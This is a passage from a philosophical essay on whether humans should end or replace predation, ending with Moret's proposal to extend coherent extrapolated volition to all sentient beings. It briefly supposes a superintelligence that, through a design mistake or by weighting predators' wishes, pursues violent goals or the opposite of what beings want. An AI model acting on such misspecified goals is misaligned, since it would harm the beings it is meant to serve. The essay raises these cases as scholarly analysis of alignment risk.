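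That exchange is an improvement only if herbivores have good lives, and McMahan is not confident that they do. In his closing reply he says his view is closest to Horta's, that most wild animals' lives contain more bad than good. Horta's main reason is that most species produce far more young than can survive, so most animals die soon after they become sentient. David Benatar, another philosopher in the forum, concluded that we have reason to desire the extinction of all conscious animals, because injury, disease and old age would continue without predators. Casal called carnivores unintentional mercy killers. If a wolf often spares a deer a slower death, ending predation prevents less suffering than we would estimate from the number of kills. McMahan can reply that birth control would leave fewer deer to starve, but disease and old age would remain.

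Casal also asked why anyone with such powers would get rid of carnivores when they could put sedatives in predators' saliva and endorphins, the body's own painkillers, in the blood of prey. The tiger could then hunt much as before, and its victims would die with less pain. If the drugs also prevented terror during the chase, suffering alone would give little reason to object to predation. Gruen had similarly suggested reducing the pain of prey, and McMahan rejected the idea because we also have reason to protect their lives. This is a good answer if the prey have good lives ahead of them, but it makes his case against painless predation depend on how good wild animals' lives are, which he says he lacks the expertise to judge.

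### Species, nature and rights

McMahan writes much more about the value of predatory species than about the interests of individual predators. He grants that a species may have *impersonal value*, meaning that its existence is good without being good for anyone, but he doubts that this value is very great. New species have always replaced old ones, and few people think the world would be better if the earliest had survived and humans had never evolved. He also imagines a rare and repellent carnivore that eats only the people of one remote region. Nobody would ask those people to tolerate it to preserve the species. He argues that if human suffering can outweigh a species' value, so can animal suffering.

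His main real-world example is the Siberian tiger, which he raised in a second New York Times column, "Predators: A Response", quoted by Bramble, and developed in the 2015 chapter. Because only a few hundred of these tigers were left in the wild, their decline had already done whatever ecological damage it would do in the region. Humans could let the rest disappear or gradually restore tigers to the large area where they used to live. McMahan thinks either might be ecologically safe. But restoration would bring lasting terror and early death to the other animals there, so his argument favours letting the tigers disappear, unless another predator would take their place.

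In his closing reply, McMahan allows that it might still be right to keep some Siberian tigers, both because they could prove useful and because their existence has value in itself. Hunting has little bearing on this choice, since nobody has a duty to a possible tiger to create it so that it can hunt.

McMahan answers the complaint that ending predation is "against Nature" by saying that nature is not an agent, let alone a wise one, and that evolving naturally does not make a species sacred. When the ecologist Paul Falkowski told him, "Your values are not the values of nature," McMahan replied that ecology can be used to predict what an intervention would do, but not to judge whether it would be good. This is a sound reply to people who treat nature as a moral authority, but it does not answer the narrower claim that hunting is good for tigers because it is part of how tigers live.

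Regan objected that wild animals are competent to run their own lives and that humans should let them be. McMahan thinks this confuses species with individuals. Prey species survive without help, but an individual gazelle would do much better if someone protected it from predators.

Some defenders of animal rights now accept that intervention could be permissible. The philosophers Connor Kianpour and Eze Paez defend this view in *Red in Tooth and Claw No More*, a paper that GRÉEA, a research group in environmental and animal ethics, announced in its notice *Nouvelle publication*. They argue that people who care about animals' well-being may deny that humans have a duty to redesign nature, but must concede that redesigning it is permissible in certain circumstances. They derive this permission from Regan's own theory, an account inspired by the political philosopher Thomas Pogge, and a libertarian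 view of animal rights. They think environmental ethics should still forbid it.

Their conclusion matters because it does not depend on adding up everyone's suffering, as a utilitarian argument would. A critic can reply that predators have rights too. Changes that affect only which animals will be born are easier to defend than sterilising a living tiger or altering its brain. Even where redesign is permissible, it doesn't follow that anyone should do it.

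### Changing predators that are already alive

Pearce wants to abolish suffering throughout the living world. He takes both extinction through contraception and genetic reprogramming seriously, and he is also willing to change living predators. He draws on an experiment in which researchers steer a rat with electrodes in the pleasure centres of its brain. A lion with a similar implant, a small camera and a tracking device could receive a burst of pleasure for leaving a zebra alone, and it would be fed cultured meat. Pearce stresses that the implant would never cause pain, and he thinks the lion would never feel coerced.

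If this worked, a living lion could give up hunting at once without frustration, which neither of McMahan's methods would allow. But the rats show only that reward can guide an animal's movements, not that it can suppress a strong drive to do something else. A lion might enjoy the stimulation and still want to hunt, as a person can enjoy a meal and still crave a cigarette.

Pearce also describes Kamunyak, a lioness in Kenya who adopted baby oryxes at least six times between 2002 and 2004 and defended them from other predators. She shows that a lion can treat prey as its own young, but she was a single animal, and a UNESCO official thought she must have "a mental aberration".

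Some critics say that a lion that doesn't hunt is no longer a true lion. Pearce answers that a nature that causes terrible suffering isn't worth keeping just because it is natural. That may be right, but it doesn't settle what the lion loses, or whether altering a drive wrongs the animal that has it. In a more cautious 2024 paper, Pearce, Bruers and others propose changing only later generations, partly because altering a living animal could be painful and partly because people might see it as a violation of the animal's nature.

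### Would a painless death be better?

Bramble argues that if humans could control the ecological effects, killing predators painlessly would be better than turning their descendants into herbivores, and might be better than doing nothing.

Bramble argues that a genetic programme would not benefit most of the gazelles born after it began, because they would never have existed without it. Which animal is born depends on which sperm meets which egg, and any large intervention changes when animals mate. Killing the predators, however, would immediately help every gazelle already alive. The reasoning about future gazelles also applies to the hunting interest, since a future tiger without the drive to hunt has lost nothing if it would not otherwise have existed.

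McMahan's argument depends on less suffering occurring, whether or not any particular gazelle benefits. In his 2015 chapter, he describes a future in which "different animals" live longer and die less terribly. Bramble doubts that reducing harm is a reason to act when no individual is better off for it. This is hard to accept, because people have a reason not to bury leaking poison that will sicken a town in two hundred years, even if burying it also changes who will live there. But anyone who counts future suffering in this way should explain why the future pleasures of hunting do not count as well. McMahan can give these pleasures less weight than suffering and add that herbivores have pleasures of their own, but he can't dismiss the pleasures of hunting merely because the tigers that would have enjoyed them will never exist.

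Bruers and colleagues reply to Bramble by appealing to the predators' own interests. Under the genetic method, predators would live, breed and bond with their young. A mother would probably find it less distressing to watch her cubs eat more plants than to watch people kill her cubs. Bramble could avoid the point about the mother's distress by imagining that all the predators die at the same moment, but they would still lose the rest of their lives.

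Bramble accepts that death is a serious harm to a predator, but uses an imaginary case to defend inflicting it. An evil scientist has brainwashed a large group of people to hunt down and kill others. Nobody can cure them, and they feel intense pain if anyone locks them up or stops them killing. Bramble thinks the authorities should kill them painlessly if the only alternative is to let the murders continue.

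The brainwashed killers resemble a tiger behind a fence, because stopping them hurts them even though they are not to blame. But killing them seems acceptable because the example stipulates that nothing else would save the victims. A fence might protect gazelles without killing the tiger. If cultured meat and a heavy ball gave the tiger a tolerable life there, killing it would take away that life without making the gazelles any safer. Killing it painlessly would be kinder only if being unable to hunt made it suffer so badly that its life was no longer worth living.

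## The objection that substitutes distort a predator's nature

A tiger kept behind a good fence, with cultured meat to eat and a heavy ball to play with, might live longer and more comfortably than any wild tiger. Some critics think it would still live badly, or that the people who arranged its life would have done something wrong. They give several reasons, often together. The tiger might lack something that makes a tiger's life good. People might have replaced something wild with something they designed, or taken over the affairs of an animal that could manage by itself. If they also removed its urge to hunt, they might have violated its nature.

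Some of these complaints don't imply that the tiger is worse off. A person can wrong somebody without making her life worse, for instance by reading her diary and never mentioning it. The distinction matters because a sentientist value target directly includes only the interests of sentient beings. Harm to the tiger therefore counts, but other wrongs count only if they make some sentient being's life worse.

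### The ball as a sign of loss

In *Defining Environmental Justice* (2007), as quoted by Cripps, Schlosberg argues that tigers hunt and eat other animals, and "they only play with balls when deprived of that capability". Nussbaum took the Bronx tiger's interest in its ball as a sign that it had found another way to be a predator, but Schlosberg takes it as a sign of what the zoo has taken away. Similarly, a prisoner in solitary confinement may grow fond of a mouse and still lack company. Schlosberg also suspects that keepers give tigers balls because killing makes humans uncomfortable, and that this discomfort stops humans from understanding what tigers can do.

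Nussbaum can't easily dismiss this, because she thinks an animal can be deprived without noticing. But Schlosberg's factual claim is too strong. Kittens play with objects even when they haven't been deprived of anything, and a cat that catches mice every night will still chase a string. We can tell from a tiger's play that it likes the ball, but not whether it misses hunting.

Newbrook's *Justice, Environment and Virtue in Martha Nussbaum's Capabilities Approach* (2017) summarises a more detailed argument about wolves that the philosopher Daniel Crescenzo made in 2012. When a pack hunts, its members use their keen senses, feel the excitement of the chase, cooperate, and form and carry out goals. Much of a wolf's reasoning is about how to catch prey, so it is hard to describe a good life for a wolf without hunting. Crescenzo adds that at least some predators can't easily separate the ability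 to kill from these other capacities. If he is right, a ball on a rope is a poor substitute because it replaces only the struggle at the end of the hunt, and a wolf can catch it without a plan or a pack.

This would harm the wolf, and a sentientist should count that harm. But most of what Crescenzo describes happens before the kill. A pack that trailed a moving lure for several miles would still track by scent, plan and cooperate, and would mainly miss the satisfaction of killing. Crescenzo also doesn't offer his argument as a justification for leaving elk to the wolves. Newbrook points out that an elk eaten alive loses all its capabilities, while a wolf that is given food loses the use of some.

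### Is being eaten part of a gazelle's flourishing?

Schlosberg also thinks Nussbaum misunderstands the gazelle. He thinks part of the flourishing of animals is "to be the protein for other life forms". An acorn may become an oak or feed a squirrel, and a gazelle may breed or feed a tiger. He counts either outcome as flourishing, provided we recognise that creatures flourish in systems and in relation to one another. If he were right, the conflict would disappear, because a successful hunt would be good for both animals.

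Cripps replies that this confuses the gazelle with its species. As Nussbaum also saw, predators may help the herd but not the gazelle they kill. Cripps compares that gazelle to the slaves of ancient Rome, whose heavy labour did not help them flourish even if Roman society depended on it.

Her clearest example is a lifeboat that can hold nine people but has ten in it. They will all drown unless somebody goes overboard, so each person has an interest in one of them being sacrificed, but nobody has an interest in being the one.

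A defender of predation could extend the example. If the ten people drew lots, each would have a nine in ten chance of living instead of none, so each would have reason to agree to the draw. Gazelles might likewise have better prospects in a herd thinned by tigers than in one that overgrazes and starves. This would be a good argument for keeping tigers where nothing else controls the herd. But the person who loses the draw still dies, and nobody would need to draw lots if a boat with room for all ten arrived. In the same way, birth control that kept the herd within its food supply would remove the need for tigers.

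Schlosberg later conceded part of this. According to Cripps, he acknowledged in a 2009 paper to the American Political Science Association that ecosystems stay stable at the expense of individual animals, so their claims can conflict. He still thought justice should cover both. Nussbaum would also question that stability. In The New York Review of Books, she treats the "balance of nature" as a form of the Romantic idea that nature is peaceful while city people are anxious and envious, and she finds no evidence for it.

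### The use of danger

To salvage part of Schlosberg's claim, Cripps asks whether the risk of being eaten could be good for an animal, even though being eaten is not. Her example comes from a 2006 proposal by a group of scientists to bring Old World cheetahs to North America. The pronghorn, an antelope-like animal, probably evolved its great speed to escape an American cheetah that is now extinct. Without a predator fast enough to test it, a pronghorn may never fully use one of its most distinctive abilities. Perhaps it would live a fuller life if cheetahs hunted it, as some mountaineers think they live more fully because they risk a fall.

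She objects that pronghorns, unlike mountaineers, do not choose their risks. She adds that the scientists did not show that running at full speed benefits an individual pronghorn, and that something other than a cheetah might make it run. If the pronghorn needs only to be chased, a mechanical pursuer might do. Its case is then much like the tiger's, since each animal may need a chase that somebody could arrange without a death.

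Simon Hailwood, a philosopher at Liverpool, raises a related objection in unpublished work that Cripps cites. He argues that being edible is part of being an embodied animal, so it is odd for Nussbaum, who stresses the animal body that humans share with other creatures, to want to stop animals from being food. But a gazelle behind a fence is as edible as before. The fence only stops predators from eating it, and Hailwood would need a further reason to think the gazelle is worse off for that.

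### If both cannot flourish

Cripps accepts Schlosberg's view that hunting is central to a tiger's flourishing but rejects his view of the gazelle. She therefore thinks the two animals cannot both reach Nussbaum's threshold.

She explains this with an idea that the political philosopher John Rawls took from David Hume. Principles for sharing things make sense only when resources are scarce enough for people to disagree about them and people's needs are compatible enough for a fair settlement to exist. Human societies roughly meet this condition, but a healthy tiger and a healthy gazelle do not, because their needs conflict even when each is living normally.

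Cripps suggests that justice might require less of humans toward wild animals. Human institutions would have to avoid undermining animals' capabilities and repair the damage they had already done, but would not have to protect a gazelle from a tiger in its natural habitat. She acknowledges a difficulty with this view. Many people think we owe a quick death to a deer hit by a car, and it is hard to see why we would owe nothing to a deer in the same pain after a predator has maimed and abandoned it.

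Under this proposal, keepers would still owe zoo tigers amends for their captivity. She says the fairest treatment might, at first glance, be to feed them meat from humanely killed animals and give them something that mimics a hunt. She also considers whether justice could require painlessly killing a captive tiger that nobody can release, though the needs of its species might count against this.

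Her argument that the two animals cannot both reach the threshold is valid, but it depends on what "central" means. Suppose hunting is central because a tiger needs to stalk, chase and seize things. A good substitute could then provide most of what it needs, and the gazelle could live. The two animals' claims are incompatible only if the tiger needs the death itself, or something that nobody can provide without one. Schlosberg's observation that wild tigers hunt does not establish such a need, because in the wild the chase and the death occur together.

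### Wildness

Other critics care less about whether the tiger flourishes than about who shaped its life. Hailwood (2000), in *The Value of Nature's Otherness*, argues that if nature has value because it is other than us, we should respect its independence from human design and purposes. This otherness isn't limited to wilderness, since gull droppings on a street corner and a spider crossing a living room have it too. Hailwood later turned to predation in *Bewildering Nussbaum* (2012), an article on Nussbaum's theory of justice.

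A zoo tiger therefore keeps some of its otherness, because people chose its enclosure and food but did not design its instincts. If we value that otherness, a fence and a ball would be less objectionable than breeding tigers that have no wish to hunt, since they leave the drive as evolution made it. Concern for the tiger's welfare may instead favour breeding out the drive, which avoids the frustration of leaving it unmet.

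Hailwood calls otherness a final but extrinsic good. It is final because it is worth respecting for its own sake, and extrinsic because it depends on a relation, namely nature's independence from us. His account covers even a small rock on Mars. Crushing the rock might destroy something valuable, but it would not be bad for the rock. So losing otherness does not in itself harm anyone, and objecting to a tamed tiger on this ground does not show that the tiger is worse off.

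Newbrook reaches a similar conclusion in discussing the environmental philosopher Eric Katz, who thinks natural things have an autonomy that they lose when people manage them. For Katz, a restored forest is like a forged painting, because it lacks the history that gave the original its value. Newbrook imagines bears in a large reserve that seems entirely natural to them. Rangers secretly keep the deer out, keep the bears' favourite foods stocked, and provide robotic deer to chase, or perhaps a drug that makes the bears hallucinate a hunt. The bears depend completely on humans and never find out. Newbrook finds it hard to believe that this arrangement is unacceptable for the bears, who notice no limit on what they can do.

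Newbrook still objects to the reserve because of the attitude behind it. People who set out to run the lives of all wild animals must believe they have the technical ability and the moral right to decide what is best for every other species. He calls this hubris and thinks a humble person would not attempt such a project.

Good evidence that an intervention was safe would greatly weaken the charge that humans are overconfident, but it wouldn't show that they have the authority to intervene. Still, humility is harder to admire when others suffer for it, as the gazelle would here. A sentientist could also give wildness some weight indirectly, because many people care about it and would be unhappy if humans managed every wolf. Their unhappiness would count against intervening, but as a harm to those people rather than to the wolves.

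### Animals that can run their own lives

Regan urged wildlife managers to leave animals alone and let these "other nations" shape their own destiny. Critics asked why people should then rescue a child, but not a sheep, from a predator. In the preface to the 2004 edition of *The Case for Animal Rights*, he answered that young children can't survive without help, whereas wild animals are naturally able to live on their own.

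In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka turned this thought into a political theory. They regard domesticated animals as fellow citizens and wild animals as members of sovereign communities, whose territory humans should enter only as visitors. On their view, humans may still deflect a meteor from a wild region or pull an animal out of the ice, because neither act threatens the community's independence. Ending predation would threaten it, since humans would have to control wild animals' food and movements indefinitely.

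Donaldson and Kymlicka avoid Schlosberg's mistake. They admit that saving one deer from a wolf does the deer no harm. But they object to a system that removes the risk for every deer, because they think it would limit the deer's freedom to develop and explore their abilities. They compare this to the difference between protecting a child at a moment of danger and prohibiting everything that might ever endanger children.

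Part of this objection is a claim about harm. An animal probably lives better when it can decide where to sleep, when to move and which path to take, and a small enclosure takes those choices away. A fenced tiger therefore has a strong claim to a large and varied territory, but a much weaker claim to hunt gazelles, because the freedom to run one's own life doesn't obviously include ending somebody else's.

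The comparison with nations has the same weakness. Foreign governments should usually leave a competent nation alone, but they have less reason to do so when one group of its inhabitants is killing another. A defender of the comparison can answer that tigers, unlike murderous humans, have to kill to eat, but a tiger given cultured meat doesn't.

Substitutes may also wrong a predator without harming it. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against her will wrongs her even if the operation cures her, because the decision was hers to make. A tiger may hate being fenced in, but unlike the patient, it has no view about who is entitled to make that decision. In The New York Review of Books, Nussbaum accepts that intervention is often objectionably paternalistic and that we should respect animals' choice of a way of life, but she counts this as a *prima facie* reason, which stronger reasons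 can outweigh.

### Changing the drive itself

A substitute leaves the tiger's urge to hunt in place and tries to satisfy it. Removing the urge would make the substitute unnecessary, but many people find that worse because they think changing an animal's basic drives violates its integrity, even if the animal never feels the loss.

The philosopher Bernard Rollin disagreed. He used the word *telos* for the needs and drives that make up an animal's nature, "the pigness of the pig". He thought people must respect the telos an animal has, so if a hen longs to nest, it is wrong to keep her in a cage where she can't. But he did not think they must preserve that telos in later generations. In *The Frankenstein Syndrome* (1995) he proposed the principle of conservation of welfare, under which genetically engineered animals should suffer no more than the parent stock did before the change. Rollin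 thought it would be better to give ordinary hens somewhere to nest than to produce hens that were perfectly content to lay in a cage, but he did not think that creating the contented hens would wrong them.

Rollin's principle would permit the heritable changes that McMahan discusses, provided the altered tigers suffered no more than unaltered ones, but it would forbid a partial change that left them with the urge to hunt and a body unable to do it.

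Blind hens are the standard test of this view. Some chickens carry a mutation that makes them blind from birth, and in crowded conditions they seem to do better than sighted birds, with less of the pecking that strips hens of their feathers. If less suffering is all that matters, egg producers who insist on crowding their hens should apparently switch to blind ones, but most people are appalled by the suggestion. The philosopher Paul Thompson called this the "blind chicken problem" in a 2008 article in *NanoEthics*.

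Some of their reasons have little to do with integrity. Producers crowd hens to save money, and could give them more room instead of breeding blind hens to fit the abuse. This complaint does not apply to tigers, because more room would not let a tiger catch gazelles without killing them. Blind hens also lack a sense that other hens use in many ways, such as to find food and explore. A rule that counted lost pleasures as well as suffering might therefore rule out blind hens in any decent housing. It would also apply to a tiger that had little to enjoy because breeders had removed its interest in stalking and chasing along with its readiness to kill.

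Some people would still object to a change that did the animal no harm. The philosopher David Cooper, whom Newbrook cites, thinks that engineers who create ultra-docile animals, or animals that pain does not distress, lack humility and are dissatisfied with whatever is alien to them. Cooper may be right about the engineers' character, but a docile animal could have a good life even if its makers had bad motives.

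Crescenzo (2016), in *Nonhuman Animals and the Promise of the Capabilities Approach*, holds that an individual has value because of its form of life and not because of the capacities it actually has. This principle might support the objection better. Someone could argue from it that a tiger born without the urge to hunt lacks something that belongs to its form of life, much as a bird born without wings does. But if all tigers were born this way, then after enough generations they might have a new form of life in which hunting plays no part, and they would no longer lack anything. The argument is therefore weaker against changing the whole species than against changing a few animals.

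### A living tiger and a new one

The objection is stronger when an operation or a course of drugs would remove the urge to hunt from a tiger that is already alive. The tiger might never miss hunting, but a loss can be harmful without being felt. Painless death, for example, deprives an animal of everything it would have enjoyed later. Even a sentientist who cares only about experiences can therefore say that an altered tiger is worse off if it has fewer pleasures over the rest of its life than it would have had unaltered.

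If the altered tiger enjoys its life as much as before, whether it has lost anything depends on what makes a life go well. It has lost nothing if only experiences matter. It may have lost something if, as Nussbaum believes, using its natural powers is good for an animal whether or not it enjoys using them. Sentientism by itself is compatible with both views, because it is a view about whose interests count, not about what those interests are.

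Consent is a further problem. Nussbaum tentatively accepts contraception for animals because she thinks they would probably agree to it if they could. Clare Coffey objects in The New Atlantis that sterilising cognitively impaired people without their consent is arguably a serious violation of their dignity, even when it serves their welfare. Her objection would apply at least as strongly to altering a tiger's desires. The objection is weaker if the tiger would otherwise spend its life frustrated behind a fence, since guardians often have to choose between treatments that a patient cannot understand.

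Selective breeding, like the interventions Bramble discusses, changes which animals exist, so a cub bred without the urge to hunt has not lost a hunter's life. Editing an embryo is harder to classify, because the edited tiger may be the same animal that would have developed without the edit. If so, it might have had a hunter's life, and one can ask which life would have been better for it. The answer would again depend on how good each life was, so Rollin's concern with welfare is still relevant. But his rule compares new animals with their parent stock, and this tiger should be compared with what it would have become without the edit.

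### Drives that few people would protect

When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the small cubs fathered by other males. Mothers who lose their cubs become fertile again sooner, so the new males can breed before rivals drive them out. This behaviour is as natural as hunting, and it has also helped make lions what they are. Yet few people would think a keeper wronged a male lion by moving the cubs out of his reach.

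Schlosberg could say that killing cubs is an occasional act, while hunting shapes a predator's whole way of life. That difference is real, and a lion probably loses less by being kept from killing cubs than by being kept from hunting. But this reply appeals to how much the animal loses, so it gives up the idea that a behaviour deserves protection simply because it is characteristic of the species.

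People who object on grounds of wildness or self-rule can more easily be consistent. They can say that humans should not interfere when wild lions kill cubs, just as they should not when lions kill zebras. But their objection is then not specific to hunting. It applies to any natural behaviour in a wild place, however little the animal would lose without it, so we can't use it to judge how large a predator's interest in hunting is.

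Domestication is a problem for the objection from integrity, because people have been altering predators for thousands of years. Katz and another environmental philosopher, J. Baird Callicott, call domesticated animals living artefacts, but a dog doesn't seem to have a worse life merely because humans shaped its ancestors. Breeding has certainly harmed some dogs. Many pugs struggle to breathe, and under Rollin's principle it was wrong to breed them that way. The principle doesn't rule out breeding a healthy border collie, which will stare at sheep, stalk them and chase them, but seldom tries to kill them. Shepherds kept most of the wolf's hunting behaviour and weakened the final step, the kill. It is hard to say whom this wronged, if anyone, since wolves went on hunting as before and the collie never had a wolf's urge to kill in the first place.

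## Moret: ask what predators and prey would want on reflection

Nussbaum, McMahan and Schlosberg each decide on the animals' behalf what a tiger may claim and what humans owe a gazelle. Moret would instead have an AI work out what the animals themselves would want if they could think about it. His proposal, SCEV, extends CEV to every sentient being.

### How the procedure works

Yudkowsky explains extrapolation with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. A friend who knew this would give him box B, since Fred wants box A only for the diamond. Yudkowsky calls this deeper wish Fred's *volition*, as opposed to his decision to ask for box A.

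Moret applies the same idea to every sentient being. The AI would build a detailed model of each mind. It would then alter these simulated minds, for instance by giving them more knowledge and more time to think, and see what they wanted. Finally, it would act on the wishes that cohere, meaning roughly those that agree or can at least be satisfied together. The AI would alter only the models, leaving the beings themselves unchanged.

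Moret argues that a squirrel's values can be extrapolated even though it can't reflect on them, because every sentient being at least wants good experiences and wants to avoid bad ones. Humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, and in both cases the changes to the model supply the missing ability. He admits that nobody knows what a squirrel would want after extrapolation.

Moret would include any being with more than a negligible chance of being sentient. In a passage he cut from the paper and later posted in an online discussion of it, he suggests multiplying the strength of a being's interests by the probability that it is sentient. A dust mite would then get some weight, but less than a gazelle with equally strong interests.

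### Why consult the animals directly?

Yudkowsky thinks CEV can protect animals without consulting them, because if their interests ought to count, humans who knew more and thought longer would want the AI to count them. According to Moret, the computer scientist Stuart Russell holds a similar view. Russell thinks human preferences already include the well-being of animals, and that an AI would act on those preferences less short-sightedly than humans do. He also thinks it would be hard to justify building a machine that cares more about animals than people do.

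Yudkowsky adds on Arbital that a few committed people might be enough to protect animals, because under CEV a small group with a strong preference can outweigh a large group with a weak one. He doubts that most people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for them in other ways, so he expects a minority strongly opposed to it to prevail.

This hope is reasonable for farm animals but much less reassuring about predation. Factory farming continues only because people keep doing it, whereas lions will hunt unless somebody stops them. Some people may also strongly want lions to go on hunting. A contributor to *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post ASI futures*, an online discussion, asks how confident we can be that no living human's extrapolated volition would include keeping parts of nature as they are, or living a pastoral life among unmodified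 animals. If CEV lets a determined minority block cruelty, it might also let a similar minority of nature lovers block a plan to protect gazelles.

Moret gives several reasons for including animals directly. One is that leaving them out would be unfair, which he illustrates with a men-only version of CEV. Another is that people have inflicted enormous suffering on farm animals for the sake of taste. If men had treated everyone else that way, we would have even less reason to trust a system based on men's wishes alone. Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align* (2026) similarly argues that aligning today's chatbots with prevailing human preferences could amplify the low priority that people now give to animals.

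Moret's main reason is that people might cause far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth, either by spreading wildlife to other planets because they love nature or by running simulations of evolution so detailed that the simulated animals could suffer. Under CEV, only human sympathy could prevent this, whereas SCEV would also count the new animals' own wishes as soon as the animals existed.

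Yudkowsky objects that including animals would be unfair to people who don't want them included. Moret replies that anyone an AI can affect has a claim to be heard, and that earlier societies might have found it just as natural to leave out powerless humans. Moret's reply seems right about fairness, but it doesn't show that consulting animals would produce a usable answer.

Moret doesn't conclude that anyone should build SCEV. A system that cared about digital minds might create vast numbers of them and misjudge how much they suffered. A mistake in its design might make it pursue the opposite of what every sentient being wants. People who preferred CEV might resist so fiercely that animals ended up worse off. In the online discussion, Moret said a critic's points had lowered his confidence that implementing SCEV would be best overall.

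### The wishes of predators

An AI that consults every sentient being has to consult predators such as lions. Yudkowsky worried that animals' volitions might be so unlike ours that we would dislike the results of including them, and Moret considers a version of this worry about predators. Many wild animals want to hunt, so an AI that served their wishes might acquire violent goals.

Moret answers that the AI would also consult the victims. The wish to be free of intense suffering is probably the strongest wish a sentient being can have. In a catastrophe with an astronomical number of victims, each victim's wish would count against it, and the predators' wishes would have almost no chance of prevailing. He accepts that nobody can rule out the danger, but thinks it is much smaller than the danger of leaving animals out of the AI's values.

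This is a good answer to the fear that lions might lead a superintelligence to fill the galaxy with prey. But Moret compares two AI designs, not a world with predators and a world without them. His answer also relies on astronomical numbers of victims, while an ordinary hunt involves a few lions and one gazelle.

A gazelle that a lion is eating alive surely wants the pain to stop more than a well-fed lion wants to hunt, and one lion kills many animals in its life. If the AI simply added up wishes by their strength, which is only one possible rule, these kills would count heavily against hunting. The comparison is closer when the gazelle dies before it feels much. It then mainly loses the rest of its life, which a gazelle may never think about. The AI's estimate of how strongly the gazelle would want to go on living could depend on how the AI extrapolates its wishes.

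SCEV would probably interfere with some hunting, although Moret's paper doesn't say so. He thinks that if humans spread wildlife through space, an AI guided by SCEV would almost certainly prevent astronomical suffering once the animals existed and their wishes counted. The same AI seems to have little reason to ignore painful predation in Kenya, at least if it could prevent that as easily.

Moret also calls predators' preferences "corrupted". He may mean that lions would give them up on reflection, or that an AI should discount them even if lions kept them. Discounting harmful preferences would be a separate moral rule that doesn't follow from extrapolation alone.

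### Extrapolating a lion

SCEV gives weight to what a lion would want after reflection, which might differ from what it wants now. Yudkowsky's definition of CEV lists several changes to make to a model of a person, and we can try making the same changes to a model of a lion.

The first step is to add knowledge to the model, perhaps that people will bring the lion meat. This is like telling Fred where the diamond is. The lion would then have no reason to hunt, unless it also wanted the chase. The added knowledge would include the fact that gazelles suffer when lions catch them. But it is possible to know that someone is suffering without minding it, as a torturer does.

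More time to think might not help either. In an example on Arbital, someone wants revenge on the Capulet family until a long conversation about how revenge affects civilisations changes his mind. The conversation works only if he cares about what happens to civilisations. As far as anyone can tell, a lion cares about things like food, rest, its cubs and its pride, so an argument for sparing gazelles would have to start from one of these. Its care for its cubs is the most promising, because Kamunyak, the lioness who adopted baby oryxes, shows that a lion's protectiveness can extend to prey. But she seems to have been very unusual, and most lions might never reach the same attitude, however long they reflected.

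Human hunters are some evidence that predators might still want to hunt on reflection. They know far more than lions and can think about what they do, and many still enjoy hunting. But no hunter has gone through anything like the extrapolation Yudkowsky describes.

Another of Yudkowsky's changes is to make us "more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred has decided to kill Steve because he hates him, though he claims to be protecting others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition. This is persuasive because the murder is wrong by Fred's own standard.

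A lion presumably doesn't wish to be a better lion, and if it doesn't, this step leaves its drive to hunt unchanged. Yudkowsky distinguishes what is human from what is *humane*, meaning what humans, being human, wish they were. We have no reason to think that lions have a comparable ideal. A much cleverer model of a lion might form one, but its ideal could depend on how the designers made it cleverer. One model might be appalled by killing, and another might come to regard hunting as an art. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability in a volition *spread*.

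He also wants the model to reflect how people would develop together, because social life can make them nicer. Lions socialize mostly with other lions. If the AI modelled lions and gazelles growing up in one society, with a shared language, they might well come to care about each other. It is harder to say whether real lions have any stake in how that imaginary society turns out.

The designers could avoid all this by adding concern for prey to the lion's model. Moret comes close to doing so when he says that extrapolated models would "know more, reason better, and be more cooperative", and would therefore necessarily hold more reasonable ethical views. Knowing more and reasoning better improve the lion's thinking. But if being more cooperative means giving things up for the sake of gazelles, the designers have changed what the lion wants. Similarly, if someone modelled a woman who hates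 opera and gave the model a love of opera, they could not use it to find out what she wants.

The word "necessarily" is also too strong. Elsewhere in the paper, Moret says SCEV wouldn't necessarily reach the moral truth, even if there is one. He therefore can't assume that a lion with better information and reasoning must agree with him about predation.

Moret could reply that giving a lion the power to reflect already changes it enormously, so adding some sympathy is hardly more objectionable. A highly intelligent lion without sympathy would be no closer to the real lion than one with it. If so, neither model is a reliable guide to the lion's will.

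Yudkowsky uses *distance* to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance, because he would agree at once that he wants it. A lion could not follow an explanation of any moral view, so all its reflective wishes are very distant. Yudkowsky would have an AI give distant wishes less weight, especially wishes that it take some action rather than avoid one.

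### Would an uplifted lion be the same lion?

An AI could also change the lion itself. *Uplift* means raising an animal's mental capacities, perhaps to a human level or beyond. SCEV doesn't require it, but Moret thinks animals' extrapolated volitions might include it. An uplifted lion could tell us what it thinks of hunting. Unlike Nussbaum's cat, it could also understand why somebody stopped it, and perhaps be glad.

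The lion gains nothing from this if uplift destroys it and replaces it with a cleverer animal. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy raised a similar objection to CEV, arguing that it would in effect replace humans with an enhanced version designed by AI. In reply, Moret considers two accounts of what it takes for an individual to survive. On one account, a lion is a living organism and survives as long as its metabolism continues without disruption, which uplift could easily allow.

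On the other account, a lion is a psychological being and survives only if its mental life is continuous. Moret borrows conditions for this from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The changes should be gradual and add abilities without sacrificing old ones. The individual should keep its memories and many of its basic desires and relationships, and still be able to use its old abilities from time to time. Humans should choose each step freely. For animals that can't understand the choice, Moret suggests requiring that uplift not undermine their control over their lives.

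These conditions make it harder to use uplift to remove the hunting drive. A lion could perhaps lose that one desire and keep enough of the others to survive. But if its new conscience kept it from ever stalking or chasing anything, it would stop using some of its old abilities. The safest way to preserve the lion would be to leave it the drive and give it something harmless to hunt. The uplifted lion might therefore still need a substitute for prey, though it could tell its keepers whether the substitute satisfied it.

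### When the wishes don't cohere

Suppose that, on reflection, the lion would still want to hunt and the gazelle would want to live. Both might want clean water and protection from a meteor strike, but they would disagree about a fence between them. If SCEV acts only on what all sentient beings would agree to want, it does not settle what to do about predation.

According to Arbital, the AI should leave a matter alone where extrapolated wishes do not cohere. If everyone wants to avoid destruction by a runaway AI but people disagree about pizza toppings, it should protect them and let them choose their own pizza. Yudkowsky similarly says that an AI should keep acceptable options open where reflection could lead to several conclusions.

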